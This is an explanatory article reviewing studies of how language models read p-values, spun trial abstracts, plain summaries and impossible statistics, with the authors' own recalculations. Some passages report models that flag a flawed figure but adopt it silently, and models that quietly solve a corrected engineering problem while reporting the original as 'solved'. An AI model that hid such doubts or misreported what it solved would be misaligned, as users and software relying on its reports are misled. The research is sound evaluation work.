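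Smaller models often did better than larger ones from the same company. McShane told Kellogg Insight that newer and bigger models may be better at imitating human responses, mistakes included, though he called this speculation. Another possible explanation is that the correct answer was always Option A. A model could get a perfect score by ignoring the p-value and picking the bigger number, or by favouring the first option. Claude 3 Haiku had a perfect row, but in the describe task without the limiting phrase, it wrongly said 141 times that the groups were no different, always at p-values outside the five that the paper's main tables report.

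### The chance that Drug A is better

Arithmetic gives the answer to the describe task, but the right prediction depends on how likely Drug A is to be truly better, and estimating that requires a prior distribution. The prompt told the models to assume that nobody had studied these drugs before, which McShane and colleagues treat as grounds for using a flat prior.

With a flat prior, the analyst's opinion about the true difference after the trial follows a normal curve centred on the observed 8 points, with a standard deviation equal to the standard error. The probability that Drug A is better is the share of that curve above zero. The share below zero is the same size as one tail of the curve used to calculate the p-value. A two-sided p-value counts both tails, so one tail is p/2 and

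probability that Drug A is better = 1 − p/2.

For p = 0.049 this gives 1 − 0.0245 = 97.55%, and for p = 0.051 it gives 97.45%. Even at p = 0.26 the probability is 87%, so by this calculation Drug A is the better choice in every version of the question.

A more sceptical prior lowers both figures but keeps them close together. For 300 and 295 patients per group, the figures are 93.7% and 93.4% if the Bayesian expected differences of less than 10 points, and about 63% and 62% if the Bayesian gave exact equality a 50% chance beforehand. Under either prior, the gap is too small to explain a change from 100 answers for Drug A to none.

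### When the prompt includes the 2016 principles

McShane and colleagues expected a warning to help. They repeated every question with the American Statistical Association's six principles added to the prompt, and again with just the principle against basing conclusions only on a p-value threshold. Averaging their counts over the 12 models gives these percentages of correct answers.

| Task and p-value | No principles | All six principles | Threshold principle only |
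|---|---|---|---|
| Describe (no limiting phrase), 0.049 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Describe (no limiting phrase), 0.051 | 83% | 75% | 73% |
| Predict, 0.049 | 98% | 87% | 73% |
| Predict, 0.051 | 29% | 5% | 13% |
| Decide, 0.049 | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Decide, 0.051 | 58% | 58% | 58% |

Adding the principles to the prompt did not improve decisions and lowered the other scores. At p = 0.051, Claude 3 Haiku predicted a better result on Drug A every time with the plain prompt, but never with all six principles added. Gemini 1.5 Pro described the cancer study correctly 100 times at p = 0.051 with the plain prompt, 11 times with all six principles, and never with the threshold principle alone.

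McShane and colleagues suggest that the models give p-values and thresholds extra weight because the principles mention them so often. The principles may also have made the models more cautious, since they mostly list things a p-value cannot do. On the prediction task at 0.049, the threshold principle cut Gemini 1.5 Flash's answers for Drug A from 100 to 0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 100 to 55. This caution lowers scores here because cautious answers count as errors, though it would have raised them when Weise and colleagues asked models to judge false statements.

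One odd result shows the problem with that key. When given the threshold principle, Gemini 1.5 Pro never predicted a better result on Drug A at any of the five main p-values, even 0.01. McShane and colleagues call this inexplicable. But they report no other kind of wrong answer from this model on the task, so it must have answered each time that nobody could determine which drug was better. That answer is too cautious at 0.01, but the model's predictions were among the few with no jump, and they scored zero.

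This defence does not cover the describe task, where caution is wrong. The principles hurt some models' performance on that task, and a company that pasted them into an assistant's standing instructions in 2024 could have made its summaries worse.

The principles did sometimes help. McShane and colleagues later tested o3 Mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. With the plain prompt, it got 100 predictions right at 0.049 and none at 0.051. With the threshold principle, it got 37 right at 0.051. On the describe task without the limiting phrase, the same principle raised its score at 0.099 from 16 to 87. It still failed the decide task at 0.051 about four times in five under every prompt. The paper's discussion correctly describes o3 Mini as dichotomous too, but does not mention these gains.

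### Is the answer key fair?

"Cannot be determined" is a defensible answer to the prediction question. No p-value can establish which drug is better, and McShane and Gal conceded in 2016 that someone who treats the true recovery rates as fixed and unknown could choose this answer, though they insisted that a Bayesian must choose Drug A. A statistician who uses tests as decision rules could even defend giving different answers at 0.049 and 0.051, since a rule that rejects below 0.05 is designed to separate them.

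Neither defence justifies the models' answers. If nobody can determine which drug is better at 0.051, nobody can at 0.049 either, but the models almost never said so at 0.049. Among the human editors, 4 of 31 at *Cognition* and 3 of 33 at the other journal gave that answer at both p-values, which is consistent. The decision-rule defence fails because the prompt did not mention a threshold that the researchers had fixed beforehand. A model following such a rule should also have been strictest when asked to decide, but most were stricter when asked to predict.

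In *Some natural solutions to the p-value communication problem*, Gelman (2017) blames the use of significance tests "to finesse real uncertainty". By that standard, an unqualified answer of "Drug A" at p = 0.049 is as suspect as "cannot be determined" at p = 0.051.

The decide task also has a weakness, because it leaves out information relevant to choosing a drug. A reader of *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence* (2017), a post on Gelman's blog that shares its title with McShane and Gal's second paper, objected that nobody can sensibly choose a drug without knowing its price and side effects. Another reader pointed out that the survey asked only which drug would maximise the chance of recovery. That answers the objection for the human version, but McShane and colleagues dropped those words when they asked models which drug physicians should prescribe. A model could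 reasonably have responded that it needed more information, but the same information would have been missing at both p-values.

Single-letter replies also poorly reflect how people use an assistant. Someone who asks about a trial gets a paragraph, which has room for "probably Drug A, but the evidence is modest". McShane and colleagues asked the models to explain some of their answers, and the explanations relied on the 0.05 threshold. ChatGPT 4o wrote that 0.049 was "statistically significant at the conventional 5% significance level" and that at 0.051 there was not enough evidence to reject the null hypothesis. Both are standard textbook statements, correct but incomplete, and a doctor who read only one would get a very different impression of the drug from a doctor who read only the other.

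McShane and colleagues also removed the p-value in a handful of trials, and ChatGPT 4o still wrote that the summary did not mention whether the difference was statistically significant. They take this as a sign that the habit is deeply ingrained. It is weaker evidence than the rest, because there is a reasonable concern here, even if asking about significance is a clumsy way to raise it. Without a p-value, an interval or a sample size, a reader can't tell how noisy the comparison is. With 25 patients per group, 52% against 44% would be 13 recoveries against 11.

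These results may not apply to assistants in use now, because twelve of the models date from 2024 or earlier and o3 Mini came out in January 2025. McShane and colleagues doubted that larger models and more training data would fix the problem, and thought it might take a radically different kind of AI. Their own results give some reason to be more hopeful. One limiting phrase took Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 0 to 100 on the describe task at 0.051, and one principle helped o3 Mini with predictions, so at least part of the failure came from how the models interpreted the question. A user can check a current assistant by pasting the same abstract into two separate chats, once with p = 0.049 and once with p = 0.051, and comparing the conclusions.

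## Summaries of clinical trials for clinicians and patients

McShane's models had to answer with a letter, but an assistant that summarises a trial chooses which numbers to keep and what to conclude, after the paper's authors have already made their own choices about both. When a trial's main result is not significant, these choices tend to go wrong in one of two opposite directions. The no-effect error treats an inconclusive result as evidence that the treatment doesn't work. *Spin* is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the trial's results support, for example by leading with a subgroup of patients who happened to do well.

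### One breast cancer trial, two abstracts

In 2014, Isabelle Boutron and colleagues collected 30 abstracts of cancer trials that contained spin and rewrote each one without it. They also replaced the drug names with "treatment A" and "comparator B" so readers couldn't rely on what they already knew. One of the trials compared two treatments in 400 postmenopausal women with advanced breast cancer. Its primary outcome, the main measure chosen in advance, was the time until the cancer progressed.

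The hazard ratio was 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14 and p = 0.43. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which something happens in two groups. Here, among women whose cancer had not yet progressed, the rate of progression was 8% lower on treatment A.

| | Original abstract, with spin | Rewritten abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Main result in words | A was "as effective as" B | A was "not more effective than" B |
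| Reported only in this version | Share of patients who benefited: 42.2% on A, 36.1% on B (p = 0.26); median length of response: 19.0 months on A, 10.8 on B | Time to treatment failure (hazard ratio 0.96, p = 0.69); deaths: 35.4% on A, 33.5% on B |
| Conclusion | A was "at least as effective", with results "slightly favoring" it, and is an additional option | A was not more effective |

Neither version describes the result well. The interval runs from a 26% lower rate of progression on treatment A to a 14% higher one. A hazard ratio of 0.85 fits the data as well as a ratio of 1, so the trial supports "no difference" no more than it supports a 15% reduction. The rewritten abstract therefore makes the no-effect error.

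The original wording, "as effective as", also means that the treatments are equal, which is good news for a new drug when it is compared with an established one. To support that claim, researchers would have to decide beforehand how much worse treatment A could be and still count as equally good, and then find that the confidence interval excludes anything worse. Spin and the no-effect error leave opposite impressions, but a writer can create spin by making the no-effect error.

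### What leading journals print

Models learn from journal articles, and assistants summarise them, so how journals report results matters. *A review of high impact journals* (Hemming, Javid and Taljaard, 2022) examined 50 trials with non-significant primary outcomes, published between 2017 and 2019 in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA*, *The BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. In 28 of the 50 abstracts (56%), the conclusion amounted to a claim of no difference between the treatments. Another 19 (38%) reported little beyond "not statistically significant", two favoured one treatment, and only one acknowledged uncertainty.

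Of these 50 abstracts, 48 included a confidence interval, so their authors had the right information but ignored it. The ORBITA trial, for example, compared a procedure to widen narrowed heart arteries with a sham procedure in 230 patients with angina. Patients who had the real procedure gained 16.6 more seconds of exercise time, with an interval from −8.9 to 42.0. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a gain of 30 seconds, which the interval includes, but they concluded that the procedure did not increase exercise time by more than a placebo. Carlin's simvastatin example has the same fault.

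The 56% figure probably overestimates outright errors. Hemming and colleagues counted phrases such as "did not improve" as claims of no difference, and a large trial with a narrow interval can justify such a phrase. But only four of the 50 abstracts gave any justification.

Spin seems to be more common elsewhere. *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts* (Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues, 2025) found it in 35 of 66 abstracts (53%) of allergy and immunology trials with non-significant primary results. Audits in other fields found rates from 47% to 71%. These audits used broader criteria than Hemming's review of conclusions, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, an assistant that repeats what it reads could make different mistakes depending on the journal.

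### How spin changes a model's reading

Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, gave Boutron's 30 pairs of abstracts to 22 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and several specialised medical models, and asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how likely treatment A was to benefit patients, based on each abstract. The models' ratings were on average 3.38 points higher for the spun version than for the rewritten one. The gap was 0.71 for the human experts in Boutron's study.

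The experts also rated the spun studies 0.59 points less rigorous and 0.38 points less important, which suggests the spin made some of them suspicious. The models rated the spun studies slightly more rigorous and 1.26 points more important.

Yun and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each abstract contained spin. The models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time, but spin still raised its rating of the treatment more than it raised the experts' rating. Similarly, models often don't challenge false statements that they could identify when asked.

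The 3.38 needs careful interpretation because the two versions of an abstract don't always contain the same results. In the breast cancer pair, the rewritten version dropped some favourable figures and added an unfavourable one. In a pair about detecting precancerous changes in the cervix, the spun version gave a subgroup's detection rates (14.4% against 11.4%), and the rewritten one gave the rates for everyone (21.8% against 19.9%). A reader who rates the rewritten version lower is partly responding to weaker data. The experts read the same pairs, so the different results alone don't explain why the models' gap was much larger. The gap also doesn't show which version the models misjudged. Part of it may come from models taking "not more effective" literally and rating the treatment too low.

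Spin also passed into summaries for the public. Yun and colleagues had all 22 models rewrite the abstracts at a fifth-grade reading level, then had two models rate the treatments from those summaries alone. Both rated treatments higher when the original abstract contained spin, Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 2.47 points and GPT-4o Mini by 3.59. The gap depended much more on which model judged the summaries than on which model wrote them. No patients read the summaries, so the experiment did not measure how much the spin would mislead a person.

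Some prompts reduced the effect on the ratings.

| Prompt | Average gap in rated benefit, spun minus rewritten |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 3.38 |
| Question plus the model's own earlier verdict on whether the abstract contained spin | 2.59 |
| Question plus the correct verdict | 1.94 |
| Instruction to look for spin first and then answer, in one prompt | 1.14 |

The last prompt is easy for anyone to use, but it may make a model more pessimistic in general. For the cervical trial, it lowered GPT-4o Mini's rating of the spun abstract from 7 to 4, an improvement, but it also lowered the rating of the rewritten one from 3 to 2. An assistant told to look for spin could make the no-effect error more often, and Yun and colleagues did not test for that.

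### Using models to flag misleading conclusions

The same weakness can be useful to journal editors. Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, reasoned that a conclusion is probably misleading if a model misclassifies the trial from the conclusion alone but classifies it correctly from the whole abstract. They took 250 cancer trials from seven major journals and asked three OpenAI models whether each trial had met its primary endpoint. The best, o1, was right for 92% of the trials when given only the conclusion and 97% when given the title and full abstract.

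For ten trials, o1 wrongly answered "positive" from the conclusion alone and corrected itself when given the full abstract. Six of these conclusions didn't mention the primary endpoint, one reported an improvement in a subgroup, and one listed good and bad results without identifying which was primary. The other two were false alarms, because the conclusions correctly named the better treatment but o1 mistook the comparison treatment for the new one. An editor who checked these alerts could find something worth fixing in eight of the ten, which is a good result for a test that takes little effort. The method cannot catch the no-effect error, because a conclusion that "A does not work" leads the model to answer "negative", which the answer key counts as correct.

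Other researchers have used models to estimate how common spin is. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, a model flagged possible or probable spin in 296 of 663 psychiatry abstracts (44.6%). On 60 abstracts with known answers, it had caught every case of spin and correctly cleared 91% of the abstracts without spin. If those error rates hold for the 663 abstracts, Colquhoun's screening arithmetic implies that about 39% contain spin and roughly one in eight flags is false.

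Small models that run on a single computer are less reliable. In *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026) tested them on one element of spin, *outcome switching*, in which researchers plan to measure one thing and then report another as the main result. The models judged whether the two outcomes in each pair matched. Three models voting together were right 90% of the time, but always answering "different" would have been right 79% of the time. About one in ten of the models' explanations contained invented details.

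### From "these patients improved" to "patients improve"

A summary can report the right result and still extend it to people the trial did not study. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes: dropping a quantity or a limit on the group ("children with diabetes in this study" becomes "children with diabetes"), changing past tense to present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

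In one case, the original text reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at two stated weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug an "effective and safe treatment option" for these patients and omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

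Of 100 original medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one of these broader kinds of claim. The numbers below are for summaries of the same abstracts under three prompts.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

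Asking for accuracy made the summaries broader in three of the four models. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, though they have no direct evidence for that explanation. Adding the American Statistical Association's principles to McShane's prompts also backfired.

They also compared model summaries of 100 full articles with summaries that medical experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, and reported that the model summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad claims. That figure is an odds ratio (4.85), which exaggerates the ratio of probabilities when the event is common. For example, ChatGPT-4o wrote 65 broad summaries, 3.25 times the number of broad abstracts (20), but the odds ratio is (65/35) ÷ (20/80), or 7.4.

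Peters and Chin-Yee's paper itself contains an instance of dichotomania. They recommend Claude because the tendency to overgeneralise "was not observed" in its summaries, which did not differ significantly from the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 broad summaries (p = 0.064) and ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41 (p = 0.047), and of the two they list only ChatGPT-4.5 as overgeneralising. The evidence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is better, since it produced the fewest broad summaries of the newer models under every prompt they tested it with.

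The harm these changes do depends on how people read them. Some of the changes Peters and Chin-Yee counted were very mild. Llama, for example, wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing blood clots after hip or knee replacement, where the original used the past tense. But Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) found in *Generics in science communication* that such wording matters more to the public than to scientists. They showed 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees a set of research conclusions, some in the unqualified present tense ("Statins reduce the risk..."). Laypeople thought these sentences applied more broadly than most scientists did, and found them more credible. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them higher still. A scientist who checks an assistant's summary may therefore approve a sentence that patients will interpret more broadly than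 the scientist does.

The no-effect error is worse in the present tense. One trial found that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of extra heartbeat. In its summary, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which turns one nonsignificant comparison into a general reassurance about coffee.

### "No difference" or "not enough data"

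Doctors often want an answer based on all the trials of a treatment, which systematic reviews aim to provide. Cochrane, an international non-profit, publishes many of the most respected ones. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025, later presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations) introduces MedEvidence, a benchmark of 284 questions drawn from the conclusions of 100 Cochrane reviews. A model receives the studies behind a conclusion and must say whether an outcome is higher, lower or no different with the treatment, whether the effect is uncertain, or whether there is insufficient data.

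A careful summary of a non-significant result has to distinguish between the last three answers. "Insufficient data" means that the studies don't allow the comparison at all. "Uncertain effect" means that the reviewers made the comparison but could not draw a conclusion from it.

DeepSeek V3, the best of the 24 models, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. All the models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose and often confused with "no difference". Telling the models to grade the quality of each study did not solve the problem and reduced DeepSeek V3's accuracy by nearly 20%.

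Some of that confusion comes from the answer key. The question writers labeled a conclusion "no difference" whenever the reviewers wrote "no difference" or "no significant difference". Suppose a review covered only the smaller trial of Drug A, with its 8-point advantage and p = 0.11, and reported "no significant difference" in recovery. A model that answered "uncertain effect" would be marked wrong, although its answer is better than the key's. The benchmark measures agreement with Cochrane reviewers, who sometimes make the no-effect error.

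Polzak and colleagues also report that DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review's conclusion and 41% when none did, which they take as a sign that models lack scepticism. But they decided whether a study agreed by asking DeepSeek V3 to answer from that study alone. So the 92% mostly shows that when the model gets the right answer from each study separately, it also gets it from all of them together.

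### What lay readers understand afterwards

Few experiments measure what people believe after they read an assistant's summary. In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 Americans without medical training read three expert-written Cochrane summaries, then three summaries that GPT-5.2 wrote after they had asked it questions about the research. They averaged 9.03 on comprehension questions after the Cochrane summaries and 9.83 after the GPT-5.2 summaries (p = 0.009). Twenty-seven people scored higher after the GPT-5.2 summaries and 13 scored lower.

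Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice could explain some of the gain. The chat may have helped as much as the summary did. Guo, Sohn and Leroy (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, compared human-written and model-written summaries without any chat. Readers rated the two similarly but understood the human-written ones better.

In the 2026 study, Chan and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how highly people rated a summary and how well they understood it, although 50 people are too few to rule out a modest correlation. A company that improves its summaries using thumbs-up ratings could be optimising for something other than understanding.

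Chan and colleagues left methodological details out of their questions, so their experiment can't show whether readers took a non-significant result as proof of no effect. The closest evidence comes from summaries that people wrote. In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*, Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned American and Norwegian adults to different descriptions of a trial of whether wearing glasses prevents covid-19. Depending on the version, 21% to 36% of readers who were given a margin of error picked the correct description of the range of possible effects, compared with at most 4% of those who weren't. Describing the overall uncertainty in plain language also helped. In the United States, 37% of readers then understood how uncertain the benefit was, compared with 21% of those whose version didn't mention the uncertainty. In Norway, the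 figures were 53% and 42%.

### A plain summary that avoids both errors

Here is how an assistant might summarise the breast cancer trial for a patient, using only the numbers in the two abstracts.

> Researchers compared two treatments, A and B, in 400 women who had been through menopause and whose advanced breast cancer had grown despite earlier hormone treatment. They mainly wanted to know which treatment would hold the cancer back for longer. The cancer progressed at a rate about 8% lower on treatment A, but the trial was too small to measure the difference precisely. The results fit anything from a 26% lower rate on treatment A to a 14% higher rate. So this trial doesn't show which treatment works better, or that they work equally well. By the time of the analysis, about one in three women in each group had died. The researchers reported that patients tolerated both treatments well.

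Most of the explanation is in the second paragraph. It gives the direction of the result, which "no significant difference" would leave out, and the range, which "slightly favoring treatment A" would leave out. The past tense and the description of the women limit the claim to the people in the trial.

The summary leaves out two results that look good for treatment A. Half the women on treatment A had progressed by 5.4 months, and half of those on treatment B by 3.4. A patient would naturally read this as two extra months, but if the rate of progression were steady and 8% lower on treatment A, the median would rise only from 3.4 months to about 3.7, a gain of about nine days. The two-month gap reflects only the point when half of each group had progressed, while the hazard ratio covers the whole trial. The summary also omits how long the cancer stayed under control in women whose tumours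 responded, which the original abstract gives as 19.0 months on treatment A and 10.8 on treatment B. Only 17.5% of each group responded, about 70 women in all, and comparing just those women loses the protection of random assignment.

A doctor would want both results with those warnings, plus the hazard ratio and its interval. A patient would be better served by a figure such as how many women in every 100 on each treatment were free of progression after six months. Neither abstract gives one, so an assistant with access to the full paper should look for it there.

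An assistant also has to notice numbers that can't be right. The opening illustration in Yun and colleagues' paper has an odds ratio of 1.46 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 1.4, which does not contain the estimate.

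## Weighing sources when one reports an impossible statistic

An estimate outside its own confidence interval is easy to spot, but catching other impossible statistics takes a line or two of arithmetic. An assistant that combines several sources has to do that arithmetic without being asked, then rely less on any source that fails the check. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models do this. They ran over a million trials, mainly on six models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two models that anyone can download, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think.

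In each trial, the model was the assistant in a workplace chat where four sources estimated the same number. At an investment firm, the number was the share of customers a company keeps; in a marketing team, the revenue from each dollar of advertising; and in a county health department, the share of residents with an infection. Pradhan and Goley varied what one source, an in-house analyst, said. The analyst always gave an estimate, sometimes with a method, and sometimes with both a method and statistics. In the trials most relevant here, they changed a few characters to make the statistics impossibly good.

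### Checking the numbers by hand

The investment analyst studied 2,400 customer accounts and found that 75% stayed. The standard error of that rate is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.0088,

or 0.88 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 73.3% to 76.7%, which is 3.5 points wide. The altered message gave 74.97% to 75.03%, a width of 0.06 points and nearly 60 times too narrow. Because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, an interval that narrow would take about 8 million accounts. The check only works in one direction. The unaltered message gave 72% to 78%, which is wider than the formula requires, but real data often vary more than the formula assumes.

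The marketing analyst ran an experiment in 14 regions and, in the altered message, reported p = 0.00003. Pradhan and Goley call this impossible because of how a permutation test works. Suppose a company advertises in 7 of the 14 regions, and sales are higher there. The test shuffles the labels "advertised" and "not advertised" among the regions B times and counts the shuffles, b, that give a difference at least as large as the real one. The p-value is

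p = (b + 1) / (B + 1).

The added ones count the real assignment, which is also an arrangement that chance could have produced. Even if no shuffle matches the real result, p cannot fall below 1/(B + 1), or 0.001 with 999 shuffles. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, complained that many genetics programs left out the ones and printed p-values of zero. In a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none of them differed between the groups, and no correction for multiple testing would remove them. (If the program can draw the same shuffle twice, the exact p-value can be slightly below 1/(B + 1).)

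Extra shuffles can't lower the smallest possible p-value once the test has tried every arrangement. There are 3,432 ways to choose 7 regions out of 14, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. A two-sided test doubles that minimum, because swapping the two groups gives a difference of the same size. The analyst's 0.00003 is about a tenth of the one-sided minimum.

But the message never mentions a permutation test. An ordinary t-test on the 14 regions could check whether a dollar of advertising brought in more than a dollar. Based on the message's confidence interval (3.1 to 5.3 dollars), its p-value would be about 0.00004, so 0.00003 is possible given the information the model had.

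The health analyst's altered message reported a correlation of 0.97, up from 0.71, as a measure of how well the analyst's model predicted new data. Pradhan and Goley argue that noise in wastewater and clinical data limits such correlations to about 0.75. They also cite published correlations as high as 0.87, above that limit, so 0.97 is implausible rather than impossible. Only the investment analyst's interval can be ruled out by arithmetic alone.

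### What the models did with them

Pradhan and Goley first told each model that it was a statistical reviewer and showed it only the analyst's message. All six models criticised every valid claim, so Pradhan and Goley counted only reviews that identified the specific flaw. All six identified the impossible interval in at least 95% of their reviews. Five identified the implausible correlation in 75% to 97% of reviews, and GPT-5.4 did so in 20%. GPT-5.4 did best on the marketing p-value, identifying it in 23% of reviews, while most models almost never did. Opus 4.5 worked out the correct interval and wrote that the reported one was roughly 50 times too narrow. Sonnet 4.5 said 30 times, the figure you get by comparing half of the correct interval with all of the reported one.

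In the group chat, they measured how far the analyst pulled the model's answer with the *source preference index*:

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c),

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's number and c is the average of the other sources. An index of 0 means that the model went with the others, and 1 means that it adopted the analyst's number. In one trial the analyst said 49%, and the others said 85%, 82% and 80%, an average of 82.3%. Sonnet 4.5 settled on 52% to 55%. At 55% the index is (55 − 82.3) / (49 − 82.3) = 0.82.

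When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, the index averaged about 0.56 across the six models with valid statistics and 0.51 with altered ones. Much of that influence came from the description of the method, so Pradhan and Goley measured how much influence the statistics added beyond that of a message with a method but no statistics. Altered statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. By their standard, a sensible reader would give an impossible statistic no extra influence.

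The 74% combines the three workplaces, which differ widely. Pradhan and Goley also report the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, where 25% would mean equal weight. The shares below are averaged over the six models.

| Workplace | Method, no statistics | Method and valid statistics | Method and altered statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment firm (interval 60 times too narrow) | 42% | 60% | 47% |
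| Marketing (p = 0.00003 or 0.00008) | 64% | 77% | 79% |
| Public health (correlation of 0.97) | 65% | 74% | 79% |

These shares include trials in which other sources sided with the analyst, so they are not directly comparable with the 74%. Still, the truly impossible interval gave the analyst only about 30% of the extra influence. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gave that analyst almost the same share as when the message had no statistics (60%, 44% and 46%, compared with 60%, 44% and 45%), which meets Pradhan and Goley's standard. The other three models gave the analyst more than half of the extra influence.

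That standard is arguably too lenient. An interval 60 times too narrow suggests that the analyst made a serious mistake or invented the result, which is a reason to doubt the 75% as well. Opus 4.5's choices partly fit this reasoning when Pradhan and Goley asked it to name the most credible source instead of giving an estimate. It chose the investment analyst 94% of the time when the message had no statistics and 52% of the time when it included the impossible interval. Haiku 4.5 chose the analyst more often with the impossible interval (76%) than without statistics (51%).

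The clearest failure is in public health. Opus 4.5 identified the problem with the 0.97 correlation in 96% of its reviews, but in the chat the analyst had more influence when reporting it than when reporting the realistic 0.71.

Models were better at judging methods than numbers. When the analyst described a technique that did not suit the problem, such as a model of "latent purchase intent" for a regional sales experiment, the message had little more influence than a bare claim. Models handled conflicts of interest much worse. Revealing that a source had a personal stake in the answer moved the index by about 0.02, while giving the analyst a valid method and statistics moved it by 0.45.

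### Noticing the flaw and using the number anyway

Five of the models write readable reasoning before they answer. Another model judged that this reasoning questioned the investment analyst's interval in 12% to 29% of each model's trials, but questioned the marketing and public health numbers in at most 6%. Even when the Claude models questioned the interval, they often endorsed the analyst. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 48% of those cases, Opus 4.5 in 65% and Haiku 4.5 in 77%. In one trial Opus called the analyst's figure the "most methodologically rigorous despite the suspiciously tight confidence interval" and adopted it exactly. OLMo suggested p-hacking or an error and then also adopted the figure.

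These rates are approximate because the judge and a human annotator agreed only moderately on which reasoning counted as questioning. One of the published excerpts also discusses a marketing interval of 3.797 to 3.803, which isn't in any of the marketing messages Pradhan and Goley print.

Using a number can be reasonable even when its interval is in doubt. If the interval was misprinted, the 75% could still be correct, and the other three sources gave no method. The harm comes when the model reports only "75%" without mentioning the suspected error to the user.

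Newer models show the same gap on engineering problems. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems that each contained an impossible value or assumption, such as a load that would already have collapsed the beam. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject 12 of their combined 90. All 12 replies pointed out the flaw, but 11 then solved a corrected version and reported the original problem as "solved". An engineer who read the whole reply would probably see the flaw, but software that read only the status would miss it.

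### Looking inside two models

Pradhan and Goley also examined how Qwen and OLMo process the messages. A language model turns text into lists of numbers and updates them layer by layer. A *probe* is a simple classifier that tries to predict a property of the text from those numbers, such as whether its statistics are valid. Pradhan and Goley trained each probe on one workplace and tested it on another, so that it could not succeed by memorising one analyst's message. Each probe's score was how often it ranked a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so guessing would score about 0.5.

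Probes for whether the method suited the problem scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. Probes for whether the numbers were valid scored 0.52 and 0.56 in the chat, but 0.87 and 0.88 when the model received only the analyst's message. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the models lose the signal about validity when they combine sources.

The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. The high scores for messages seen alone count a probe that got the labels backwards as a success. For example, a Qwen probe trained on the investment messages scored 0.26 on the public health ones, which Pradhan and Goley recorded as 0.74. This shows that the model represents the altered text differently, but not that it has a general concept of an impossible number. In the chat, an OLMo probe trained and tested on the investment messages scored 0.995, so the information was still there, but the probes didn't find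 a signal that worked the same way in all three workplaces.

The other technique, *causal tracing*, tests which parts of the text affect the model's answer. Pradhan and Goley scrambled the model's internal representation of the analyst's description, restored it one layer at a time, and measured how much of the original estimate came back. Valid and altered statistics gave nearly identical results. They ran this on Qwen in all three workplaces but on OLMo only for the investment firm, and made both models answer without reasoning first. The analyst also influenced Qwen the least of all the models, so the tracing is weak evidence about why the analyst influenced Opus or Sonnet so much more.

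The researchers suggest that models learn this habit because published statistics are almost always consistent, so checking them rarely helps in training. They did not test this directly, but they tested OLMo at four stages of its later training. It got better at telling suitable methods from unsuitable ones, with the difference in the index rising from 0.44 to 0.61, but the difference between valid and altered statistics rose only from 0.02 to 0.06.

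### Telling models to check

An obvious remedy is to tell the assistant to check the statistics. Pradhan and Goley tried giving the models three instructions. The first, to think carefully and evaluate all the sources, did almost nothing. The second was to verify that each source's statistics were consistent and flag any that were not. The third was a checklist that included whether the width of the interval fitted the sample size. The table gives the source preference index for altered and then valid statistics. A good instruction would lower the first number and leave the second unchanged.

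| Model | No instruction | Verify consistency | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67, 0.68 | 0.43, 0.63 | 0.28, 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64, 0.72 | 0.49, 0.55 | 0.19, 0.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.35, 0.37 | 0.38, 0.52 |
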